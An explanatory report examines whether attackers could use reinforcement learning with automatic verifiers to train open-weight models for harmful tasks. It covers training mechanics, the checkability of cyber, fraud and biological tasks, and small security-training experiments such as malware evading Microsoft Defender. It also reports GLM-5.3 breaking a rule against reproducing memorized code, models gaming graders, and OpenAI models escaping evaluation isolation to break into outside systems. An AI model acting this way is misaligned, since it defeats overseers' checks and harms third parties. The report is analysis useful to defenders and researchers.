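# Could attackers use reinforcement learning to specialize open-weight AI models for harm?

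## What does it mean to build a reward signal for an open-weight model?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since 2024 this method has become a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers quickly. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If a program can check whether a harmful task succeeded, could an attacker download a capable model, have it attempt the task thousands of times, and use the results to train it to specialize in that task?

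The reward signal is the score an attempt receives, and the verifier is the program that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Building a reward signal for an open-weight model means writing a verifier for some task and using its results to train a copy of the model that the trainer controls. The mathematics is the same for benign and harmful tasks, and most of the published evidence on how this training behaves comes from school mathematics and code.

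### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer that keeps them private can let people use the model through an app or a programming interface, monitor what they do, and cut off their access. A developer that publishes them gives up those controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that publication is also irreversible, because a hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded, and no one can force a later fix onto those.

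"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. These matter much less to someone who wants to train a model further than to researchers who want to reproduce it, since further training starts from the weights. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, so an attacker can start from a strong model.

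### Learning from examples, learning from scores

The older way to adapt a model is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good answers. The trainer collects tasks paired with such answers and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce them, token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) used 776,000 examples to train a mathematics model, each pairing a problem with a worked solution that a person or another model had to produce. *DeepSeek-R1*, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), adds that a model trained to copy human reasoning is limited by the abilities of the people it copies.

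Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of worked solutions. In earlier work on language models, the score usually came from a second model that developers had trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) replaced that second model with a checking function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training set had about 30,000 prompts. Some were mathematics problems with known final answers, and others gave instructions that a program could check the model had followed.

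The checker has to identify right results but doesn't have to produce them. DeepSeek-AI skipped the imitation stage when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and gave the model no worked solutions during reinforcement learning. The rewards depended on whether final answers were correct, whether code passed test cases, and whether the output followed a required format. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

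A reward signal matters for misuse because it may let someone train a model to do something they can recognise but could not do or explain themselves. An automatic check, where one exists, can score any number of attempts, even if expert demonstrations of the harmful skill are scarce. The check has to be right, because training strengthens whatever earns the score, including tricks that satisfy the check without doing the task (reward hacking). The model also has to succeed occasionally before training starts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, scored 15.6% at the start of its reinforcement learning.

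### One training step

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced 164 small programming problems with unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and compare its output with the correct one. One problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers in even positions, counting from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 5 + 7 = 12.

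Suppose a model in training writes eight programs for this problem. The programs differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The verifier runs the tests on each program. Two pass every test and earn a reward of 1. The other six earn 0, regardless of how they failed. For example, one counts positions from one, another adds up the even numbers, and a third crashes.

The training software now has to turn eight ones and zeros into a change to the weights. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced. It compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

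advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. A passing program gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of attempts, as *Dr. MAS* (2026) does. Software that divides by one fewer gives +1.62 and −0.54, but the difference is unimportant.

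The software then adjusts the weights to make the two passing programs more probable and the six failing ones less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. To keep the adjustment small, it caps how much the change in any token's probability can count in one update and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. It then repeats the process with eight attempts at the next problem.

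The formula gives every token in a program the same advantage, so a pointless line in a program that passed is reinforced along with the useful ones, and only repetition over many problems separates them. Rare successes get more weight. A single pass among eight attempts would have earned +2.65, and a single pass among sixteen +3.87. The size of the reward cancels out, so rewards of 10 and 1 for a correct answer give identical advantages. Lambert and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct answer, but they used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization. It also trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt should score. The group average replaces those predictions, so training takes less compute.

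### Why the starting success rate matters

If all eight programs had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean of 0, so every advantage would have been 0 and the verdicts would not have changed the weights. The same is true when all eight pass, so the verdicts affect the weights only when some programs in a group pass and others fail.

If each of the K attempts in a group succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^K, as *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^K. Groups of 8 or 16 are typical, according to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). For 16 attempts, the chances are as follows.

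| Starting success rate | Groups with at least one success | Attempts generated per such group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | about 110 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | about 20 |
| 3 in 10 | 99.7% | about 16 |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the trainer generates around fifty times as many attempts per useful group as at 1 in 10. That may be tolerable if an attempt is a few lines of code, but probably not if it is a long sequence of actions on a simulated network.

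An average success rate can overstate how much signal is available for training. A model that always solves a tenth of its tasks and never solves the rest also has an average success rate of 1 in 10, but none of its groups would carry a signal. A trainer needs tasks that the model sometimes solves.

This waste occurs in real training runs. One of the models in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) had fallen to a 2% success rate on programming problems, and about 85% of its groups of eight attempts gave no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the weights. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a mathematics run in which 58.77% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards, and the share grew as training went on. The usual remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to keep sampling and discard the tasks on which every attempt passed or every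 attempt failed. This fills each update with useful groups, but successes remain just as rare, and the trainer still uses compute to generate the discarded attempts.

Training also works poorly when the model's starting success rate is too high. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a model that initially solved about 30% of its attempts at grade-school word problems improved from 35.3 to 47.3 on the test in 140 steps. Another version, which already solved about 77% of its attempts at harder competition problems, went from 55.7 to 55.2, which is within measurement error. The two runs differed in other ways too, so the results fit the pattern but don't show that the starting rate caused the difference.

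Training can still get a signal from tasks where every attempt in a group would otherwise fail, but only with extra work. One method is to give partial credit for correct intermediate steps. In *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents on simulated customer service, 84% of groups gave no training signal when only the final outcome counted. With partial credit, 99.6% of groups gave one. Another method is to give the model part of the solution. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found that a small model failed 147 of 2,000 mathematics problems in all 64 tries, and that more than three quarters of these still yielded no success after 1,200 steps of ordinary training. When they showed the model the first quarter of a stronger model's solution, its chance of at least one success in eight tries rose from 2.2% to 34%. Training on 128 such problems, with the hints gradually withdrawn,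 matched or beat training on all 2,000.

Both remedies have requirements that the basic method does not. Partial credit needs a verifier that can judge progress partway through a task as well as the final result. Hints need an existing solution, from a person or a stronger model. Zhu and Han had to drop 11 of the 147 problems because the stronger model failed them too. An attacker who wants a skill that no available model has cannot get hints this way.

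### Pass@k, and whether training adds anything new

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. For a single task, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same expression as before. For a set of tasks, it is the average of the pass@k values for each task.

Nobody observes p directly, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues estimate pass@k from n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded. Their estimate is one minus the chance that k different attempts picked at random from the n all failed, or 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b items from a. For the eight programs above, two of them correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Putting the observed rate of 0.25 into the simpler formula gives 68%, but that method is biased. The researchers drew 200 attempts per problem to keep the estimate steady.

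Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try each and 70.2% with a hundred. The problems varied widely in difficulty. If they had all been equally hard, a hundred tries would have solved nearly all of them. On three of the problems, the single-try success rates were 90%, 17% and 0.5%.

Researchers also use pass@k in a long-running debate about what this kind of training does. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training. Training raised pass@1, but at large k the original model matched or beat the trained one. They concluded that the method makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new abilities.

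Work from 2026 by Chen, Zheng and colleagues softens that conclusion. They saw the same decline. On two difficult mathematics tests, further training raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of formerly solvable ones were no longer solved. When they updated the model only on problems with no success so far, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above its starting level. Their method scores each failure −1 without comparing it to the rest of the group, so even a group of eight failures pushes the model away from what it tried. A group with no successes therefore gives no training signal under the group-relative formula, but it can under other variants.

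Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a reconciliation in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. When a model trains on a mixture of easy and hard problems, it mostly gets better at the easy ones. Hard problems do the most to expand the range of problems it can solve, but long training on them makes it worse at easy ones, and in a familiar field that loss can hide the gain. Some of their evidence comes from a toy image classifier, where they controlled everything the network had previously seen. If they are right, this training can add most in fields a model knows poorly, where its starting success rate is also likely to be lowest.

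Training that raises a model's success rate from 1% to 50% creates no new ability by the pass@k standard, but it could still matter a great deal to an attacker if failed attempts cost money or alert a defender. If failures have no such consequences and the attacker can use the verifier during the attack, they can instead run the untrained model a few hundred times and keep the outputs that pass.

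### Refusals, capability and scaffolds

An attacker who downloads a model can remove its refusals or train it to be more capable, and discussions of misuse tend to conflate the two. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train that habit away. The model then answers with whatever skill it already had. Capability training, which can use imitation or reward, makes the model succeed more often at tasks it was already willing to attempt. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) coined the term malicious fine-tuning to cover both refusal removal and capability training.

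A model that refuses every request fails every attempt, and the group formula scores refusal the same as inability. For an openly harmful task, refusals therefore have to be removed first, or there will be no successes to reward. This step may be unnecessary when the skill is dual-use, because the model never sees a request it would refuse. Wallace and colleagues note that harmful capability can arise as a by-product of training on ordinary science or security skills.

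A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Improving the scaffold doesn't change the model's weights. Scaffolds also work with closed models, and their builders can often move them to newer models. A scaffold that retries until an attempt passes the verifier in effect raises the model's success rate from pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does.

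Scaffolding also affects what training can do. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries on its own may succeed once in ten with suitable tools. The table above shows that most of a training run would produce no learning at the first rate, while most of it would be useful at the second. A poor score without scaffolding therefore does not show that training would fail. Experiments can also overstate the effect of training. If a test compares a trained model in a good scaffold with an untrained model without one, some of the improvement may have come from the scaffold.

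## Which harmful outcomes can be checked automatically?

Reinforcement learning needs a program that can check whether an attempt succeeded, and no such program exists for many harmful goals. A break-in to a copy of a computer system leaves traces that software can read. But a fraud succeeds when a person hands over money, and a chemical weapon exists only after someone has made it. A program can score those two outcomes only through a substitute measure.

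In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve "all tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify". Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits people.

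Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. Benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, as Wei also notes, so the evidence includes few of them for comparison.

### What an attacker's check has to do

Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task trainable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank from worse to better. The ranking is optional, because pass-or-fail results are enough for training.

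An attacker needs a check with most of these properties and one more. The check has to be fast and cheap to run, because a training run may use it millions of times. It has to be repeatable, with every attempt starting from the same conditions, so that the scores are comparable. It has to be faithful, meaning that attempts that pass also achieve the real goal, and hard to game, meaning that a model can't easily find a shortcut to passing. Unlike a mathematics verifier, it also has to avoid attracting attention, because a check that warns the target, the security industry or the police is of little use to an attacker.

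These properties can change. Wei points out that work done in advance, such as writing an answer key for a competition or tests for a programming problem, can make a task easy to check. Whether an attacker can check a task therefore depends partly on what others have already built and published.

A checkable task in a dangerous field isn't necessarily dangerous. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models to label vulnerability descriptions and incident reports with standard security codes. A program compares each label with a reference. The training included extra help on problems where no attempt fully succeeded, and it raised the models' average score over 12 benchmarks by 15.8 percentage points. Security analysts need this skill, but it doesn't give an attacker access to a network.

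The table below rates seven kinds of harmful task against the criteria. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured these tasks on a common scale.

| Task | What a program can see | Fast and repeatable | Faithful to the goal | Quiet | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Whether a program failed, and how | Yes | High for known flaws, lower for new ones | Yes | Strong |
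| Exploiting a known flaw in a sandbox | Whether the attempt gained access | Yes | High for the copy, lower for live systems | Yes | Strong |
| Evading a malware detector | One detector's verdict | Fast, but the detector changes | Partial | Often not | Partial |
| Full intrusion into a defended network | Whether the attempt reached its objective in a simulation | Slow | Partial, because real defenders react | Only in simulation | Partial |
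| Fraud and persuasion | A simulated person's response | Only in simulation | Low | Only in simulation | Weak |
| Chemical work | Written answers and computed estimates | Only for substitutes | Low | Only for substitutes | Weak |
| Biological work | Written answers and computed estimates | Only for substitutes | Low | Only for substitutes | Weak |

### Software flaws and intrusions

Among harmful uses, computer security comes closest to mathematics in how easily success can be checked automatically. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Boyi Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, because it yields unauthorized access or hidden information. The paper also claims that such tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". This is nearly true of capture-the-flag challenges, where success means recovering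 a hidden string.

Finding software flaws is harder to check automatically. Software can easily detect a crash, but large programs crash for many reasons, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that a useful check has to separate the intended flaw from unrelated failures. The trainer can compare the crash with an existing report if the flaw is known, but otherwise someone has to decide whether the failure is really new and whether it matters. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) likewise calls for graders that recognize distinct discoveries and deeper exploitation skills as well as crashes. Automatic checks are therefore best at rewarding a model for finding flaws that people already know about.

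Open-weight models can also already carry out some attacks on known flaws. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That success rate is high enough to train on, provided the successes are not all on the same few tasks.

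Live targets are much harder to train on than copies. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues call a target stateful if it remembers earlier attempts and the attacker can't reset it. A login page that locks an account after several failures is stateful, unlike a program file on the attacker's own machine. They assume an attacker gets one attempt at a stateful target, which reduces pass@k to pass@1. The attacker has to improve the AI model on other systems beforehand, and the result depends on how closely those systems resemble the real target.

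In a full intrusion, the attacker has to complete a chain of dependent steps against opposition, and a check at the end doesn't show which step failed. The security research firm Irregular tests models on such scenarios. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 did better on bounded technical tasks than on multi-stage scenarios or open-ended research on real targets. Irregular's October 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.3 used 13 multi-stage scenarios, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different assessment.

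A trainer could find some successes to reward in the three completed scenarios, but perhaps only a few, because "at least once" means that a single successful attempt was enough. In the other ten, a trainer who made as many attempts as Irregular did would have had nothing to reward without giving partial credit.

Success in a simulation may not carry over to a live network either. Simulated networks contain only the defences their builders thought to include, while real defenders investigate, change passwords and disconnect machines. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that capture-the-flag tests leave out any help AI gives to defenders. A model could get a perfect score using noisy methods that a company monitoring its network would notice in minutes. A trainer can add simulated monitoring and penalize detection, but the model then learns to avoid that particular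 monitoring.

### Evading malware detectors

A malware detector resembles a ready-made verifier because it takes a file and returns a verdict, but an attacker has only part of the check. Evaluators already test models' ability to avoid detection by security controls, as in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

Most detectors are proprietary. Vendors keep the rules and models secret and run some of the analysis on their own servers, so the part an attacker can observe may not give the same result as the whole system. Detectors also report what they find to their vendors. According to Microsoft, Defender Antivirus blocks a suspicious file and sends a sample to a cloud service for analysis. An attacker who used such a product thousands of times as a training check could end up sending the vendor thousands of examples of what the model was learning to make.

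Vendors also update detectors continually, partly in response to the files they receive. A frozen copy would give repeatable verdicts but would only measure how well the model evades an old version, while a live one would change during the run. Even a correct verdict covers only one product, not the other defences on a real network. It also doesn't show whether the file still works, since a file that does nothing will pass any good detector. These problems don't rule out training, and at least one experiment has trained a model against a commercial product, but they make success less durable than in mathematics, where correct answers don't change.

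### Fraud and persuasion

The true outcome of persuasion is a change in what someone believes or does. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, AI can generate propaganda at scale, but political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms. People are also "stateful", to use Wei, Stroebl and colleagues' term. Nobody can reset a person who has seen through a fraud and try the next version under the same conditions, and that person may report the fraud.

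Large fraud operations learn from how real people respond to their messages, as advertisers do. But those responses arrive slowly and depend on many things besides the wording, such as who was contacted and the time of day. Reinforcement learning at the scale used for mathematics would need simulated people or a language model as a judge.

Models can learn to fool such judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. In one training run against a judge with a similar weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". A simulated victim could likewise reward text that wouldn't fool any human.

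### Chemistry and biology

A program can grade a written answer about laboratory work, but someone has to do the experiment to find out whether the work succeeds, because success also depends on materials, equipment and hands-on technique. Two studies cited by CSIS show how much written and physical results can differ. In one, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. (If one in ten people succeeded without the model, about one in three would succeed with it.) In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task.

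The trial doesn't rule out a small effect, and models have improved since mid-2025. But the two results concern different outcomes, and a verifier can check only the written one. Quiz scores are an even weaker measure of practical help. A multiple-choice question tests knowledge that someone has already put into words, and a model can answer it correctly without being able to help a person whose experiment has gone wrong. Training on such questions could raise the score without bringing anyone closer to a working result. To imitate an attacker in biology, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model on curated tasks with web browsing, which are also done on a computer.

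In chemistry, software can estimate some properties of a molecule, but it cannot predict whether a particular person can obtain the ingredients, make the substance and survive handling it.

Simulation has begun to reduce the number of experiments that legitimate researchers need. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which specialized models generated thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers synthesized and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16, or about 5%, were viable. The software could not predict which 16 would work. Simulators are also imperfect, and training that rewards high scores from a simulator will tend to exploit its errors.

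Automated laboratories could run more physical tests, but each test would still use materials and time, and suppliers of those materials may screen their customers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training involved 5.3 million attempts, about 18,000 times the number of phage genomes the researchers tested. Automation may therefore help an organization that already has a well-equipped laboratory, which is the kind of actor for which CSIS expects AI to matter most in biology. It does much less for an attacker with only a downloaded model and rented computers.

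### When the check is wrong

Even in domains with strong checks, verifiers make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs. A false positive rewards a failed attempt, and a false negative rejects a successful one. If these errors strike at random, they shrink the difference in average reward between success and failure to

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

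Suppose a checker accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes. Failures then receive an average reward of 0.1 and successes 0.8, so J, the difference between them, is 0.7. The training formula subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the 0.1 that failures receive, and the model still learns in the right direction, though usually more slowly. If J is 0, the verdicts carry no information, and if J is negative, training on them pushes the model toward failure.

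Models can still learn when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. One model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But tolerance varies between models, and another collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

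Checker errors that a model can trigger deliberately do far more damage. In a controlled arithmetic task, a model trained with a sound checker reached 85.6%. With a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python", it ended at 0.6%, because it had learned to write the word instead of solving the problems. The model did not exploit a flaw that gave a reward only half the time.

This is a particular danger on hard tasks. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, and the checker wrongly accepts one failure in 100. About half the rewarded attempts are then failures. If those false positives are random, J is still 0.99 and training can work. If they come from one repeatable trick, the model initially gets about as much reward for the trick as for the skill, and the trick may be easier to learn.

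Such flaws are common in public training and test environments. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models look for wrong software fixes that would pass a task's tests. An older model found them for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and a stronger one for 57.8%, so the same tests get less reliable as models improve. Rajan also examined 873 successful attempts used to train an open coding agent, and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One of these fixes detected the test's random numbers and returned the answers from a prepared table.

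A flawed check doesn't always spoil the training. In another study in the review by Gupta and Joshi, lenient unit tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The model got credit for some wrong programs but didn't learn to depend on them.

### How GLM-5.3 reached its answers

In its October 2026 evaluation, Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 arrived at correct answers. In one set of tests, the model had to find vulnerabilities that the testers had planted in open-source code. According to Pogorelec, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. This code sometimes gave an early clue and sometimes supported something the model had already found. Those tests didn't forbid using remembered code, so this wasn't cheating, but it makes the scores a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar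 code.

GLM-5.3 cheated in separate tests, where Irregular had explicitly prohibited it from writing out code from memory. It repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking and warned that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the rule-breaking. The behaviour fits that interpretation, but the tests didn't trace it to any particular reward in GLM-5.3's training.

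According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used AI agents to build training environments and graders. To guard against reward hacking, the company counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. This test catches broken graders, but a model that breaks an instruction while reaching a correct answer will still pass the grader.

### Hardening the verifier

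Developers can look for weaknesses in a verifier before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests the verifier with fuzzing, an established method of running software on large numbers of unusual inputs. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues reported a larger effort in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026). They first asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks from five benchmarks, and found that 409 of the tasks (22%) had exploitable verifiers.

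They then used weaker models to repair verifiers against cheating by stronger models. The method first moves the verifier into a separate environment that the model under test can't alter. One AI agent, which can read the verifier's code, searches for ways to cheat, and another repairs the verifier to block them. The system accepts a repair only if known honest solutions still pass and a fresh agent can still solve the task. The first agent then starts again on the repaired verifier.

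Zeng and colleagues report these changes on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work. The percentages are shares of individual attempts.

| Stronger model | Successful cheating | Successful cheating when the model could read the verifier | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
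| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Hardening removed most ordinary cheating and left honest performance nearly unchanged, but it did much less against a model that could read the verifier. Without the step that tests each repair, Claude Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 71.2%, because some repairs rejected legitimate work. The researchers prompted the models to cheat and did not train any model on the hardened tasks, so it is still unknown how much hardening improves reinforcement learning.

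### Does reward hacking slow attackers as much as laboratories?

Cheating by models should, in some respects, slow attackers less than it slows laboratories. A laboratory wants a model that millions of people can trust with varied work, and a model that learns to cheat in one setting may misbehave in others. An attacker may need only one narrow skill and may not care how the model behaves elsewhere. GLM-5.3's use of memorized code broke the tester's rules, but an attacker would have no reason to object if it led to a real vulnerability. Jason Wei similarly argues that in scientific discovery, a system that solves only one problem is still worth having if that problem is valuable enough.

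That tolerance has limits. Tricks that interfere with the scoring program, skip the test or exploit a quirk of the simulation are useless to an attacker too, and reinforcing them wastes compute.

Attackers may also find it harder to build a sound check. Zeng and colleagues' method depends on verified honest solutions, which an attacker seeking a new harmful skill may not have. Using a language model to write the check is risky. Rajan found that when one wrote repair tests, 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. AI laboratories can also test a model on fresh problems to see whether a rising score reflects real skill. An attacker can do the same with copies of software, by rerunning a successful attack on a clean system. For fraud or biology, the equivalent test involves real people or laboratory work, so a model could train for an entire run to pass a faulty check before anyone noticed.

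Reward hacking can also expose an attacker's project. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says this was an unintended result of the models trying to solve the evaluation, and calls reward hacking a common problem in training and testing. A criminal group training a model to attack networks would face the same risk, probably with weaker containment, and an attack on an outside company could reveal the project before the model was ready to use.

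## What have researchers achieved with small budgets?

Researchers have begun to publish experiments that use reinforcement learning to specialize a small open-weight model in one security task. One experiment cost about $121 in computing and another about $1,500. The models usually improved a great deal on tasks similar to their training, often from a very low starting point, and much less on other tasks.

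### Evading Microsoft Defender

The best-known experiment comes from Outflank, a security firm that companies hire to attack their own systems. Outflank's Kyle Avery trained Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write malware that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint would not detect. According to Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*, Avery spent about three months and $1,500 to $1,600 on the project, and the finished model succeeded in about 8% of attempts. Avery estimated that the original model wrote working malware perhaps once in a thousand tries, and even that malware did not evade detection.

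Press accounts put the success rate of Anthropic's Claude below 1%, but they differ on DeepSeek. Windows Central gives 1.1% for DeepSeek's R1, while OODA Loop's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* gives less than 0.5% for DeepSeek. Both accounts trace back to an interview Avery gave to the trade publication Dark Reading. On either figure, the specialist's 8% success rate was at least seven times that of the general models. One success takes about 12 attempts on average at 8%, and about 100 at 1%. Neither account reports how many of the general models' failures were refusals, so part of the gap may come from refusals instead of lower skill.

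Researchers used reinforcement learning against malware detectors before language models could write code. From about 2017, they trained small programs to alter existing malicious files until a detector no longer flagged them, but those programs chose from a fixed list of changes and could not write new code.

### Intrusion and code-breaking tasks

Academic groups have published fuller results. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) studied Linux privilege escalation, in which an attacker with an ordinary account on a computer tries to gain full control of it. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) on two public benchmarks, AutoPenBench and Cybench. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai,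 Imolai and Lukács, 2025) trained a model to exploit weak encryption and recover a hidden string.

The table gives their main results. A task counts as solved if any of the permitted tries succeeds. The H100 and A100 are Nvidia data-centre processors.

| Test | Base model | Stated budget | Tries per task | Before | After | General models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux privilege escalation, 12 scenarios | Qwen3 4B | About $121 | 1 | 40.8% | 93.3% | Claude Opus 4.7: 100%; Gemma 4 31B: 80.8% |
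| AutoPenBench, 33 tasks | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Two H100s | 3 | 3.0% | 24.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 27.3%; GPT-4o: 21.2% |
| Cybench, 40 tasks | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Two H100s | 3 | 7.5% | 15.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 15.0%; GPT-4o: 12.5% |
| Cryptographic challenges, 50 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | One A100 | 8 | 10% or 35% | 88% | o3: 92%; GPT-4.1: 34% |

The privilege-escalation result is the best supported of the four. Normann and colleagues ran each scenario ten times, so their percentages are based on 120 runs, and they chose all their training settings without using the test. The $121 covers training the final model, including about 11.5 hours of reinforcement learning on four H100s. It excludes the experiments used to decide how to train it, and Avery's $1,500 similarly excludes three months of a specialist's time.

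The penetration-testing percentages represent very few solved tasks. On AutoPenBench, the model solved one task before training and eight after. GPT-4o solved seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved nine, so the trained model and these two could easily rank differently in a second run. On Cybench, training raised the number of solved tasks from three to six.

The cryptography paper's introduction reports that training raised the model's score from 35% to 88%, but its tables imply a rise from 10%. The 10% is the untrained model's score on all 50 test challenges, whereas the paper describes the 88% as a result on the easy ones. If the untrained model solved 35% of the easy challenges, both starting figures would be correct, and the true gain would be from 35% to 88%. The comparison with GPT-4.1 and o3 would then be unreliable, because their scores come from the full set.

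Giving the trained model eight tries per challenge also makes it look more reliable than it was. It solved only 24% of the challenges in at least five of its eight tries, compared with 2% for the untrained model. The whole training run used only about 8,000 attempts. Muzsai and colleagues trained only on easy challenges because the model solved harder ones too rarely to learn from them, and instead learned to earn the small rewards for correct formatting.

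Defenders can train models in the same way. Alam and colleagues built the labelling models in *Minerva* from four open-weight models of three to eight billion parameters. The models gained 15.8 points on average, about 11.5 from ordinary reinforcement learning and the rest from the extra help on failed problems. The best of the four rose from 48.6 to 60.2, while two models of the same size that other groups had trained on security texts scored 50.2 and 51.9. The test was not entirely separate from the training process, because 900 of the examples the researchers used to choose which version of each model to keep also appear in five of the 12 final benchmarks.

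### Where the gains came from

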